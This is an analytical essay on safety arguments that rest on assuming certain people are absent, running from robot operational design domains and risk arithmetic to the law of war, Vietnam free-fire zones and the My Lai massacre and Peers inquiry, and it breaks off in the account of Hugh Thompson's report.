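# When safety depends on assuming that no vulnerable people are present

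## Safety arguments that assume certain people are absent

Engineers, regulators and military planners often judge a machine or an operation safe on the condition that certain people stay away from it. For example, a warehouse might use a heavy, fast mobile robot to carry pallets at night. Its makers gave it no reliable way to recognise a human body, because the operator locks the hall after the last shift. An assessor who accepts that the hall is empty can approve the robot. If a cleaner comes back one evening for a forgotten phone, the approval is no longer justified, even though the robot has not changed.

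Safety arguments in very different fields assume that certain people are absent. An artillery officer may rely on civilians having left a valley, and a company that builds a chatbot for adults may rely on children not using it.

### Safety cases and the environments they cover

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. "Acceptably" means that some risk remains. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) similarly defines a safe system as one that does not harm people above a "tolerable" level. A safety case also applies only to the environment it states, so the warehouse robot's safety case, which covers a locked hall, does not support using the robot in a hospital.

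Engineers call the stated environment the operational design domain, meaning the conditions (place, time, weather, traffic, people present) in which a system's designers mean it to work. The term is most common in automated driving, where the usual definition comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. That definition includes the "requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". ASAM, an association that writes standards for car makers and their suppliers, reproduces the definition in *OpenODD* and gives two examples. The domain of a slow urban shuttle may include pedestrians and cyclists. A motorway system's domain may consist only of a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions.

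The idea also applies beyond cars. *Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany, notes that the domain of an autonomous mobile robot may include "the absence of people in the work area". Absence can therefore be a formal part of the specification, like a speed limit. The researchers explain that a system has to handle more unexpected situations in a more open environment, so full automation is practical today mainly in narrow domains, such as driverless subway trains. In open public spaces, designers have to settle for something like a very slow surveillance robot, or for a human who watches the machine. Excluding people from the domain often makes a more ambitious product possible.

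An environment assumption is a claim about the surroundings that a safety argument needs but the system itself does not make true. An absence assumption is an environment assumption that no people of a certain kind are present. For the warehouse robot, the assumption is that nobody is present. For artillery, it is that no civilians are present, and for the chatbot, that no children are. The last two are harder to check because someone has to find out who is present as well as whether anyone is.

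*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) formalizes the logic. Each layer of a system gives a guarantee that holds only under certain assumptions, and each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption. If a robot leaves its operational design domain, every guarantee further down the chain no longer holds, regardless of what the robot can physically do. In the paper's example, a robot can steer through a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it from the corridor at certain hours.

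ASAM warns against confusing the operational design domain, which describes the conditions designers intended, with the "operational domain", which is the actual conditions. It expects the two to differ in most cases and accepts that no practical definition will cover everything a vehicle may meet. The two can also diverge after approval. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) lists the repurposing of robots for tasks beyond their original safety limits among the field's main difficulties, and calls for developers to communicate their assumptions clearly. The warehouse firm may add a night shift in a busy season without anyone remembering that the approval assumed there would be no night shift.

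### How much of the safety comes from the assumption

Analysts usually rank a risk by combining its probability with the severity of the consequences, as *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) describes in a survey of safety arguments. Where the possible victim is a person who should not be there, the probability has two factors:

risk per hour = chance that someone is present × chance of harm if someone is present

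Suppose that in any given hour the chance of a person being in the hall is 1 in 100,000, and that the robot would injure such a person with a chance of 1 in 100. The risk is then

1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

or 1 in 10 million per hour. A single robot running day and night would injure someone about once in 1,100 years. Now suppose that the true chance of presence is 1 in 100, because staff have a habit of cutting through the hall. The risk becomes

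1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

or 1 in 10,000 per hour, which means an injury about every fourteen months. With a fleet of a thousand such robots it means one every ten hours. The risk is 1,000 times higher although the machine has not changed, and no amount of testing the robot in an empty hall would have revealed the difference. To get back to the original figure through better engineering alone, the makers would have to cut the chance of harm from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

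The source of the figure for presence therefore matters a great deal, and very small figures are hard to establish by observation. If each hour is independent of the others, about 300 consecutive empty hours, or less than two weeks, are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of presence in any given hour is below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 empty hours, or 34 years. In practice, such a low figure almost always rests on something other than observation, such as a lock, a rule or a belief about how people behave. The independence of the hours is also doubtful. People arrive in bunches, at shift changes or at harvest time, so a quiet fortnight may be poor evidence about the week after it.

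The formula is a simplification in other ways. It gives the chance that someone is harmed, not the number of people harmed, so analysts of rocket launches use population density instead. Its two factors can also be linked. Designers who believe that a hall is empty have little reason to make the robot slow down, so the belief that keeps the first factor low may raise the second.

### Keeping people out, looking for them, declaring them absent

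An operator can support the assumption that people are absent by keeping them out. Fraunhofer mentions safety cages around robots and isolated, monitored routes for driverless trains. A barrier keeps the assumption true as long as it stays intact, and an inspector can check it without knowing anything about the robot. But barriers are expensive, and operators can rarely fence off a valley or a city street.

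Looking for people is more flexible. A sensor, a patrol or an observer checks the area, and the operator stops the system on finding someone. This adds a factor to the formula, the chance of a missed detection, meaning a person who is present but whom the check does not find. With presence at 1 in 100 and harm at 1 in 100, the check can miss at most one person in 1,000 if the risk is to return to 1 in 10 million:

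1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

That standard is hard to meet for a camera in a dusty hall, and harder still for an aircraft over a forest. The calculation also assumes that the system always stops in time once the check has found somebody. Checks also go out of date, since a hall that was empty at ten o'clock may not be empty at midnight. This is why engineers build runtime monitors, components that keep checking during operation whether the stated conditions still hold and trigger a response if they do not.

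The easiest approach is to declare that people are absent. For example, an army may issue an evacuation order or draw a line on a map, or a company may state in its terms of service that users must be adults. Such declarations can have some effect because many people obey them, but they don't themselves remove anyone or identify who is still there. How many people remain after an evacuation order depends on whether they heard it, were fit to travel and had somewhere to go, and the authority that issued it may know none of this.

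A declaration that civilians have left an area can also change how the army that issues it interprets the people it finds there. Suppose an army orders the 1,000 inhabitants of a valley to leave, and 950 of them go. The 50 civilians who remain share the valley with ten enemy fighters. If civilians and fighters are equally easy to spot, a soldier who sees a distant figure and knows nothing else about it should put the chance that it is a civilian at five in six, even though 95 per cent of the inhabitants obeyed the order. (Fighters generally take more trouble to hide, which would make the chance higher.) But a soldier who trusts the declaration will conclude that the figure is hostile, because he believes that all the civilians have left.

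The soldier is judging the person by location alone. Sightings also can't correct the assumption, because every one that should count against it is counted as a sighting of the enemy. If the soldier fires, the unit may report an enemy killed, and its records will then appear to confirm that only enemies were in the valley. This was the danger of the free-fire zones of the Vietnam War, areas where forces could fire without further clearance, often on the premise that anyone there was an enemy. A company reasons in a similar way when it treats every account holder as an adult because its terms admit only adults, though less is at stake in each case.

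### What the law of war requires

The modern law of war does not allow attackers to classify people by location. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of international armed conflicts, requires attackers who are unsure of someone's status to treat that person as a civilian. Under the same article, a population keeps its civilian character even if some fighters are among it. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". This protection depends on what a person is doing, and the article contains no exception for people who are in the wrong place.

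Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those that bombard several clearly separate targets in a village as if they were one. An attack on a military objective may still lawfully cause civilian deaths, as long as the loss the attacker expects is not excessive in relation to the military advantage.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are not civilians or civilian objects. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one or that the civilian losses would be excessive. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit.

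Warning and verifying are separate duties in this list, so an army that has dropped leaflets still has to check its targets. The article ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise attacks on civilians. Articles 59 and 60 apply the same principle to places with special status, so a demilitarised zone that loses its status keeps the ordinary protection of the law. A civilian who ignores a warning or stays inside a boundary an army has drawn therefore remains a civilian, and in safety-case terms, declaring that people are absent does not remove the duty to check for them.

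How hard they must look is less clear. When they joined the treaty, several states declared what they understood by "feasible", and the United Nations agency WIPO reproduces these declarations in its treaty database. Algeria takes it to mean feasible in view of the circumstances and of the information and means available at the time. Austria treats the information actually available when a commander decided as decisive. Belgium refers to information that was available and that the commander could feasibly obtain, which at least leaves room to ask whether anyone tried to obtain it.

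How much doubt triggers Article 50 is also debatable. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, pointed out in 2023 that no authority or scholar claims that the slightest doubt bars an attack. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, note in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the United Kingdom applies the rule only in cases of "substantial doubt". They also show that the drafters replaced "presumed" with "considered", partly to make the rule easier for soldiers to understand, although lawyers commonly speak of a presumption of civilian status.

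In the 2015 edition of its Law of War Manual, the US Department of Defense denied that customary law contained the presumption. It cautioned that such a presumption would require more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to mix with civilians. The department reversed its position in July 2023. Its General Counsel, Caroline Krass, announced in Articles of War's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) that the manual now described a legal duty to presume people and objects protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A new section covers feasible steps to verify targets. The manual gives the department's view, not necessarily that of the whole US government.

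Nasu and Watts criticise the new wording because it applies beyond cases of doubt, and they ask whether it will make soldiers hesitate. That worry is somewhat reasonable for a soldier under fire, but much less so when commanders plan to shell an area they have had days to observe.

Customary law grows out of what states consistently do and accept as law, and it binds all states, while a treaty binds only those that join it. *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts, 2005) lists the rules that the International Committee of the Red Cross found to be custom. They include the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, the protection of civilians who take no direct part in hostilities and the ban on indiscriminate attacks. They also include duties to do everything feasible to verify targets, to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful and to give warning. All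 of these rules apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

The list has no rule on doubt, and Nasu and Watts consider the customary status of the civilian presumption unsettled. According to *Sources scope and application of the law on legitimate targets*, it is also disputed how far the precautions in Article 57 have become custom. Still, the duty to verify has firmer support outside the treaty than the presumption does.

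The difference matters for states that have not ratified Protocol I. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in December 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. On these questions, their forces are bound mainly by customary law. The Protocol also did not apply to the Vietnam War, because it took effect in December 1978, more than three years after the fall of Saigon.

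## Free-fire zones in the Vietnam War

In South Vietnam, the United States and the South Vietnamese government fought North Vietnam's regular army and the Viet Cong, a guerrilla movement whose members lived among farmers and were often farmers themselves. US guns and aircraft could reach almost any village, so officers constantly had to ask whether civilians were near a target. Declaring a free-fire zone settled that question in advance for a whole area, once officials had approved a boundary and troops had warned or removed the inhabitants.

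The rules came from Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the US headquarters in Saigon, which General William Westmoreland led from 1964 to 1968. Its most relevant directives were 525-3, of October 1966, on reducing civilian casualties, and 525-18, of January 1968, on artillery, mortars and naval guns.

### How officials made a zone

Directive 525-18 required the South Vietnamese government or its armed forces, "as appropriate", to approve a zone. In practice, US forces went to the province chief, usually an army officer. He had district chiefs under him and some idea of who farmed where, so he was well placed to object. But the historian Gareth Porter writes in *My Lai Probe Hid Policy That Led to Massacre* that province chiefs routinely gave approval. They also didn't speak for everyone in their provinces. A soldier who had worked in brigade intelligence in the Central Highlands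 later testified that the Vietnamese cleared areas for US operations without consulting the Montagnards, the highland peoples who lived there.

In Directive 525-3, MACV instructed planners to exclude populated areas from "specified strike zones", the official name for free-fire zones, "except those in accepted VC [Viet Cong] bases". The directive did not define an accepted base or specify who decided that a place was one. The exception applied in the places where commanders most wanted to fire. An officer can use a map or an aircraft to check the claim that a zone is empty if the zone leaves out every village, but one that includes inhabited villages has civilians in it from the first day unless troops remove them.

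Directive 525-3 called for warnings by leaflet and broadcast "whenever possible" before air strikes or operations, with due regard to the security and success of the mission. An annex added loudspeakers and teams who would talk to villagers face to face. Crimes of War's *Free Fire Zones* describes leaflets that people could not read and evacuations that left civilians behind. Neither directive required anyone to count the people still in an area before shelling began.

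The Army sometimes declared a free-fire zone because people had refused to leave. In 1967 villagers in the Song Ve Valley, in Quang Ngai province, rejected an order to leave, and the Army responded by making the entire basin a free-fire zone, according to the Toledo Blade's *Free fire situation set stage for abuses* (2003). Officers can hardly have believed the valley was empty after that refusal. The declaration depended instead on the idea that civilians who stayed had forfeited their protection. Military lawyers told the newspaper that the laws of war contained no such rule.

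### What gunners could do inside and outside a zone

Inside a zone, Directive 525-18 allowed unobserved fire, meaning fire at a place nobody is watching, against all targets and target areas. A battery could shell a track junction at night from map coordinates because intelligence officers thought the enemy used it. Outside a zone, the clearance needed to fire depended on the target and on whether anyone lived there.

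| Where and at what | Approval needed for the particular target | Observer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a specified strike zone, any target | None, once the Vietnamese side had approved the zone | No |
| Uninhabited area outside a zone, enemy forces in contact | None beyond normal artillery procedures | No |
| Uninhabited area outside a zone, other unobserved fire | Province or district chief, or the local military commander | No |
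| Uninhabited area outside a zone, chance target clearly identified as hostile | None | Yes |
| Uninhabited area outside a zone, chance target not clearly hostile | Province or district chief, or the local military commander | Not stated |
| Village or hamlet occupied by civilians | Province or district chief | Yes |

Outside a free-fire zone, even on land where nobody lived, an artillery battery needed a local official's approval to fire blind at anything except troops already in a fight. This requirement did not apply inside a zone. The approval was a weak check, because the official might be badly informed or indifferent. But he gave it close to the time of firing, and by then he might have heard that families had gone back for the harvest.

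The rules for villages were stricter. If ground troops were not moving through a village, forces had to warn the inhabitants before firing on it, even when they had taken fire from it. During a ground operation, the commander could skip the warning if he judged that it would jeopardise his mission. MACV did not limit these rules to villages outside the zones, so an occupied hamlet inside one was subject to conflicting instructions. The zone rules allowed unobserved fire at any target, but the village rules required an observer and a local official's approval. The directive did not specify which took priority. The conflict should have been rare because zones were supposed to leave out populated areas, but the exception for Viet Cong bases made it likely.

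HistoryNet defends the zones as an attempt to limit firepower. In Korea, forces could fire at anything forward of the front line, whereas in Vietnam they needed permission from province or district chiefs to shell or bomb outside the zones. The comparison is fair, since listing places where anyone may fire implies that other places need clearance, but it concerns only the people outside the zones. For those inside, the zones removed the checks provided by an observer and a local official.

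### The change of name

According to Porter, the military created the term "free fire zone" in 1965, and "specified strike zone" later replaced it. The new term appears in MACV's Directive 525-3 of 14 October 1966, so the change came no later than that. Crimes of War says the US military dropped the old term towards the end of the 1960s. That cannot be right for official usage, though it may describe when people stopped saying it. Officers questioned years later about events in 1967 still spoke of free-fire zones.

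The 1966 Directive 525-3 replaced a version dated 7 September 1965. If that version already used the new term, the old term was official for only a few months. Either way, the change did little to protect the people inside the zones, because 15 months after Directive 525-3, Directive 525-18 still allowed unobserved fire at every target in a zone.

### Clearing the Iron Triangle

Operation Cedar Falls, in January 1967, was among the most thorough attempts to empty an area. About 30,000 US and South Vietnamese troops moved against the Iron Triangle, a Viet Cong stronghold north-west of Saigon. The plan was to remove the civilians, destroy the villages and tunnels, and turn the triangle into a specified strike zone.

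On the morning of 8 January, sixty helicopters landed a US battalion at Ben Suc, the largest village. The inhabitants were told over loudspeakers from the air to stay where they were, and warned that troops would treat anyone who ran away as Viet Cong and shoot them. Over the following days soldiers took 5,987 people from Ben Suc and the villages around it to a camp, along with cattle, carts and rice. Of these people, 582 were men, 1,651 women and 3,754 children. Bulldozers then flattened the houses.

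Planners had given the South Vietnamese officials who would run the camp hardly any notice, to keep the attack a surprise. As a result, the families spent their first days there without proper shelter. The secrecy worked against the evacuation by giving them a reason to leave the camp.

Bernard Rogers, an assistant commander of the US 1st Infantry Division, flew over the triangle two days after the operation ended. In his 1974 official history, he recalled seeing many people on bicycles and on foot who appeared to be Viet Cong. He saw many more in February, during a truce for the lunar new year.

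Rogers had good evidence that the area was not empty. He took it to mean that the enemy was back, and some of the people he saw surely were guerrillas. But from a helicopter it is hard to tell a guerrilla on a bicycle from a farmer on one, and thousands of farming people had just lost their homes there. Any who had slipped back to dig up buried rice or look for a relative would have looked much the same. The operation had used tens of thousands of soldiers and moved almost 6,000 people, and the claim that nobody was in the triangle was true for two days at most.

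### Why people stayed or came back

Most people in these areas grew rice, and a family that missed a planting had nothing to eat or sell later in the year. Leaving meant abandoning their fields, as well as the family graves that custom obliged them to tend. The camps were often crowded, with little food, land or work. A farmer might reasonably choose to stay and risk being shelled rather than spend several months in a camp, particularly if he had lived with shelling for years.

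MACV understood part of this. Directive 525-3 described the war as passing back and forth over the homes and fields of the "hapless rice farmer", and said that whether he lived under the Viet Cong or the government depended largely on "factors and forces beyond his control". Directive 525-9, of April 1967, added that people who had lived under Viet Cong control were "not necessarily hostile" and might not have chosen it. If so, a person's presence in a Viet Cong area is poor evidence of their loyalties, and the reasoning behind the zones is much weaker.

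Some areas were free-fire zones only at certain hours. A soldier of the 82nd Airborne Division remembered about 200 civilians, mostly women and children, who swarmed over the rubbish dump outside Landing Zone Sally, a US base, after the dump had closed for the day. They had a right to be there until seven in the evening, when the whole area around the base became a free-fire zone. A woman who lost track of time and stayed past seven would have been a target.

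A zone needed regular checks after it opened. Neither Directive 525-3 nor Directive 525-18 set an expiry date for zones or required anyone to survey them again. Local commanders may have done so on their own initiative, and pilots who flew over the same district every day must have noticed cooking smoke and newly planted fields. But the directives gave them no procedure for shrinking a zone after such a sighting.

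Air planners elsewhere in the region did revise their boundaries. *Rules of Engagement* (Elder and Melly, 1973), an Air Force history, describes special operating areas in Laos where aircraft could attack without a controller. Planners moved the edges of these areas as friendly troops advanced and retreated. In February 1972, part of one plain had different rules by day and by night. For certain roads and rivers in Cambodia that both civilians and the enemy used, aircraft had to warn people before the first strike and "periodically thereafter". Frequent revision was therefore practical, at least where the people at risk were allied soldiers with radios, but farmers had no comparable way to report that they were inside the line.

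When the command revised its rules of engagement (the orders that set when and at whom forces may fire) in December 1971, it acknowledged that the population was "less inclined to observe curfews and restricted areas". It cited this and the withdrawal of US troops as reasons to guard against indiscriminate fire. Elder and Melly also quote a September 1970 message in which the US commander counted seven incidents in about two weeks where US aircraft had killed or injured friendly civilians. He asked for more thorough evaluation of targets, but thought that further restrictions could endanger aircrews. He did not specify in the message how many of the incidents took place in strike zones.

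### Counting the dead as enemies

Records of who died could have provided another check. If many of the dead in a zone were unarmed women, children and old men, a commander reading the reports could have seen that civilians were present and closed the zone. But this depended on someone recording those people as civilians.

Units were under strong pressure to report dead civilians as enemy fighters. The war had no front line to show who was winning, so the Pentagon measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Guernica's *Anything That Moves* calls this "body count" the military's scorecard. Officers hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy lost fighters faster than it could replace them. A dead farmer counted towards that goal only if he was reported as a guerrilla, and reporting him as a farmer might bring an investigation. In a free-fire zone the unit did not have to lie,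 because everyone there was already assumed to be an enemy.

MACV was far more careful about people its troops captured alive. Under Directive 381-46, the unit that detained someone had to record whether that person had carried weapons or documents. A suspected guerrilla became a prisoner of war only if troops had caught him fighting, he admitted having fought, or there was proof that he had. "Innocent civilians" formed a separate category, and troops had to release them and return them to the place of capture. The directive made no exception for captures inside a strike zone. A farmer detained in a zone could therefore be found innocent and returned there, then be recorded as an enemy if a shell killed him the next day.

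The same misclassification affected compensation. Under Directive 525-3, commanders were to arrange prompt payment with the province chief after an operation caused civilian casualties or damage. Headquarters could have learned from these payments where civilians were getting hurt. But no payment was due for anyone the unit had reported as an enemy.

The number of captured weapons offered a partial check on whether the dead were fighters, without relying on anyone's opinion of them. The US Ninth Infantry Division began Operation Speedy Express in the crowded Mekong Delta in December 1968. *A My Lai a Month* reports that the division counted 10,899 enemy dead and captured 748 weapons, or about 15 bodies per weapon. Guerrillas retrieved the rifles of fallen comrades, some had none, and helicopter crews that killed from the air could not always land to search, but these reasons are unlikely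 to explain so large a gap. The Army's inspector general later concluded in an internal report that civilian casualties in the operation may have numbered between 5,000 and 7,000.

*A My Lai a Month* blames command policies that turned wide stretches of the Delta into free-fire zones in pursuit of a high body count. It relies partly on a letter from a sergeant in the Ninth Division, which Type Investigations (2008) also quotes. The sergeant wrote that his superiors excused attacks on villages because the areas were free-fire zones, and that the unit shot anyone who ran. He also wrote that helicopter crews would hover over a man in a field until he got scared and ran, and then kill him. Interviews with other members of the division supported his account. Historians disagree about how typical the division was, and some reject the claim that every unit behaved this way.

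For the war as a whole, the best-known estimate is by the political scientist Guenter Lewy, whose *America in Vietnam* (1978) was largely a defence of US conduct. Lewy started from the official figure of 950,765 communist dead between 1965 and 1974. Defense Department officials believed that the figure was too high by about 30 per cent, so he reduced it accordingly and then assumed that a third of the remainder were civilians:

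950,765 × 0.7 ≈ 666,000

666,000 × 1/3 ≈ 222,000

By this estimate, US and South Vietnamese forces counted about 222,000 civilians as enemy dead, and the true number of enemy fighters killed was nearer 444,000. Lewy considered free-fire zones an important cause.

The result is only as reliable as the two adjustments. Nobody had examined a sample of the dead to find out how many were civilians, and the records counted guerrillas and farmers together, so the one third was Lewy's judgement. Assuming a quarter instead gives about 166,000 civilian dead, and assuming a half gives about 333,000. The starting figure is also uncertain, because units inflated their counts but many communist soldiers died where no US or South Vietnamese soldier could count them. These two errors may partly cancel out. Lewy's figure also covers the whole country, and there is no sound way to work out how many of these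 people died inside the zones.

### Westmoreland and the rules of engagement

In his 1976 memoirs, Westmoreland wrote that once the zones were established, "anybody who remained had to be considered an enemy combatant", and that operations there "could be conducted without fear of civilian casualties". Porter quotes both passages as evidence that the policy came from the top. On a more charitable reading, Westmoreland was describing areas that troops had already cleared, but he was still treating the clearance as complete and permanent, which it had not been in the Iron Triangle.

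Westmoreland had reportedly been blunter in 1967, when he visited Tiger Force, a commando platoon of the 101st Airborne Division operating in Quang Ngai. According to Porter's 2018 article in The Nation, he sorted people by colour. Those in relocation camps were green and safe, and the Viet Cong and North Vietnamese were red and legitimate targets. Anyone outside the camps was "pink", a communist sympathiser who was "not supposed to be there". The scheme had no category for a farmer who had stayed at home. The wording comes from men who heard the talk and described it to reporters decades later, so it may not be exact, but it is consistent with the passage in the memoirs.

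Porter also relies on Directive 525-3's exception for accepted Viet Cong bases, which the Army's inquiry into the My Lai massacre omitted from its summary of the directive. He argues that the exception implied that civilians in those bases had no protection, though he concedes that the directive did not state this. The wording supports the narrower conclusion that planners could include inhabited villages in a zone, but it does not specify how soldiers should treat the people they found there.

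Charlie Company's *The Rules of Engagement* (2020), on a veterans' website, lists free-fire zones among the restrictions on US troops and says that all the other rules of engagement still applied inside them. One of those rules required troops to order fleeing enemy soldiers to halt before firing, and then to shoot only at the legs. In the sergeant's account of the Ninth Division, however, troops killed people because they ran.

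Charlie Company's *Free-Fire Zone* also states that a commander in a zone still had to comply with the laws of war. Yet it defines a zone as an area cleared of all civilians, where forces assumed that anyone remaining was hostile. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a soldier who accepted the definition would see no civilians for the law to protect. To apply the law properly, he would first have had to doubt that the zone had been cleared.

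Gary Solis, a former Marine prosecutor, told the Toledo Blade that a free-fire zone did not entitle troops to "shoot whoever you run into". The Blade reported that the rules allowed fire only after an attack on US troops and only at military targets. These limits were stricter than any that Directive 525-18 set for artillery. Tiger Force ignored them. The Army investigated 30 alleged war crimes by the platoon, 19 of them in free-fire zones. On at least 12 occasions, platoon members entered villages and fired openly on civilians.

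At least eight officers with authority over the platoon, mostly captains and majors, swore under questioning that the zones gave the men the right to "kill anything that moved". They were facing a war-crimes inquiry and had an obvious motive to blame the rules for what their men had done, but their understanding of a free-fire zone was close to the one their commanding general later published in his memoirs.

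## The My Lai massacre and the Peers inquiry

On 16 March 1968 US soldiers killed several hundred unarmed people in Son My, a village of scattered hamlets in Quang Ngai province. Most of the killing took place in a settlement marked My Lai (4) on American maps. At a briefing the day before, the soldiers' commanders had heard that most civilians would have left for market by the time the attack began.

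The Army did not properly investigate the massacre until late 1969, after Ronald Ridenhour, a veteran who had gathered evidence of it, had written to the Secretary of Defense and newspapers had published the story. The Secretary of the Army and General Westmoreland, by then Army Chief of Staff, assigned the inquiry to Lieutenant General William Peers. *Report of the Department of the Army Review of the Preliminary Investigations* (Peers, 1970) describes the task as finding out whether earlier investigations had been adequate and whether anyone had hidden information. To do that, his team also had to establish what had happened in the village. The Army kept the report secret until November 1974. Goldstein, Marshall and Schwartz (1976) then reprinted its main volume in *The My Lai Massacre and Its Cover-up*.

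### The market-day forecast

Task Force Barker, a battalion-sized unit under Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, carried out the attack, which targeted the Viet Cong's 48th Local Force Battalion. On the afternoon of 15 March, Barker and his intelligence officer, Captain Eugene Kotouc, briefed the company commanders. The artillery was to open fire at 0725 the next morning. Several witnesses testified that Barker and Kotouc expected most of the inhabitants to have left for local markets by 0700.

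The only basis the inquiry mentioned for the forecast was that the next day was a Saturday, when people in the area normally went to market. But babies, old people and those who look after them tend to stay at home, and anyone who had left at seven would still have been close by 25 minutes later.

Some officers also believed that leaflets and loudspeakers had warned the villagers to leave. The inquiry found no record of a leaflet drop or broadcast aimed at My Lai (4) between 1 and 20 March. Aircraft had dropped half a million leaflets within about four kilometres of it that month, but these offered rewards for weapons or urged the Viet Cong to defect, and none told anyone to evacuate.

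The task force had recent evidence that civilians lived there. During its previous operation in the area, which began on 23 February, enemy fighters had escaped by mixing with civilians fleeing the battle. Barker seems not to have relied on the forecast. Kotouc and the operations officer, Major Charles Calhoun, testified that Barker thought civilians would probably be in My Lai (4) during the shelling. He decided to shell it anyway, without warning, to protect his men from an entrenched enemy.

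Barker could have checked for civilians without much difficulty. He flew his company commanders over the area that afternoon and had scout helicopters for the next morning. People were working in the rice fields around the hamlet when the shelling began, and a pilot could have seen them. An early flight might have alerted the Viet Cong, but the inquiry did not report that anyone had considered this risk.

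### How "most" became "all"

Barker's forecast that most civilians would have gone to market became more absolute as officers passed it on. Captain Earl Michles, who commanded B Company, told his platoon leaders that Barker had described everything in the area as "VC or VC sympathizers". Captain Ernest Medina of C Company testified that he had expected "no civilian population in the village", because any men, women and children would have gone to market.

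Medina told his men that the enemy would outnumber them two to one and would probably fire on them as they landed. The company had recently lost men to mines and booby traps, and many soldiers remembered him presenting the attack as a chance for revenge. He ordered them to burn the hamlet and kill the livestock. The inquiry concluded that his briefing left many of them in little or no doubt that everyone still in My Lai (4) would be an enemy, and that their mission was to destroy the enemy.

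Witnesses disagreed about whether Medina told his men to kill everyone. One squad leader, whom Porter cites in The Nation (2018), remembered Medina saying that he had orders to do so. Another soldier, James Bergthold, testified that Medina had not said this, and that the men concluded it themselves when they talked afterwards.

Neither Barker nor Medina appears to have given any instructions for dealing with civilians. A one-sentence order to hold and search anyone unarmed would have worked whether or not the forecast was right. Without it, the plan depended entirely on the village being empty of civilians.

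This account relies on memory, because the task force did not put its plan in writing, and Barker and Michles died in a helicopter crash three months later. Medina had an obvious motive to blame his superiors for the market claim, but several other people at the briefing also remembered hearing it.

### What the soldiers met

C Company landed at 0730 and met no resistance in the hamlet. The company's only casualty was a soldier who accidentally shot himself in the foot. Helicopter crews shot at a few fleeing armed men. According to Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*, an old man told Medina's interpreter that 30 to 40 Viet Cong had been there the previous evening but left before the attack. The briefing had therefore been wrong about the enemy as well as the civilians.

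Lieutenant William Calley's platoon moved through the southern half of My Lai (4), shooting people and throwing grenades into houses and shelters. It also rounded up villagers and took 70 to 80 of them to a ditch east of the hamlet, where soldiers shot them. Soldiers shot another 20 to 50 on a trail to the south. A second platoon killed at least 50 people in the northern half and committed several rapes. A third followed, burning the remaining houses and killing some of the wounded.

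The false forecast may help to explain the first shots, fired at figures moving in the fields, but it cannot explain the killings at the ditch. The soldiers there had walked their prisoners across the hamlet and guarded them, and they could see that nearly all of them were women, children and old men. In another incident, soldiers who were trying to tear off a girl's blouse stopped when they noticed an Army photographer, which shows that they knew they were not fighting a battle. Soldiers then killed the girl and the women and children with her.

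Orders could also stop the killing. At about 0920 Medina radioed the second platoon to cease fire, and it promptly did. The platoon then gathered 50 to 60 villagers, who walked away unharmed. Calley's platoon kept killing until perhaps 1030.

The military courts that heard Calley's case held that obeying an order was no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known the order was unlawful. By that standard, even an explicit order to kill everyone would not have excused the men at the ditch.

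### The number of dead

B Company had landed further east. About ten of its men fired into the hamlet of My Khe (4) and threw explosives into its shelters. The soldiers still alive at the time of the inquiry either refused to testify or claimed to remember nothing, so the inquiry could only roughly estimate the maximum number of deaths there.

| Who counted | Area | Dead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
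| Peers inquiry | My Lai (4) and neighbouring Binh Tay | At least 175–200 | Testimony of US personnel |
| Army criminal investigators | Residents of My Lai (4) only | 347 | Census of the population before and after |
| Peers inquiry | B Company's area | Possibly as many as 90 | Incomplete testimony |
| South Vietnamese district chief | Two hamlets, including both settlements | More than 490 | Report from the village chief |
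| Vietnamese list of victims | Whole village | 504 | List of the dead |

The death tolls differ mostly because they were counted by different methods and cover different areas. The inquiry's minimum includes only killings that American witnesses described and others corroborated, so it leaves out many people who died unseen in houses and bunkers. The criminal investigators' census, which the Department of the Army dates to February 1970, avoids that problem but excludes visitors and the surrounding settlements. Adding its 347 to the possible 90 in B Company's area gives 437, not counting Binh Tay. The true number was therefore probably much closer to the Vietnamese figures than to the inquiry's minimum.

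### Hugh Thompson's report

Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson was flying a small scout helicopter over the village that morning with his crew, Glenn Andreotta and Lawrence Colburn. He saw wounded civilians and marked their positions with smoke so that ground troops would help them. His radio reached only the gunships escorting him, whose crews passed his messages on. At about 0945 one crew told Barker that the smoke marked eight or nine enemy with military equipment, and Barker sent Medina to collect it. The inquiry thought the crew had probably misunderstood Thompson, whose request for medical help had become a report of enemy casualties.

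Thompson then saw American troops approaching a bunker where 12 to 16 villagers were hiding. He landed, told his crew to shoot the troops if they fired on the villagers, and persuaded one of the gunship pilots to fly the villagers to safety. He later landed again, and his crew found a living child among the bodies in the ditch. He flew the child to hospital.

Before noon Thompson reported what he had seen to his company commander, Major Frederic Watke. Other airmen confirmed the report, and some estimated that more than 100 people were dead. Watke went to Barker, who commanded the troops Thompson was accusing. Barker sent word to Medina that there should be no unnecessary killing, but by then most of the victims were dead. Barker later told Watke that he could find nothing to support the report. Watke thought Barker was lying but waited until ten that night to tell his own superior. A weaker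 version of the report reached the division's commander, Major General Samuel Koster, at about noon the next day.
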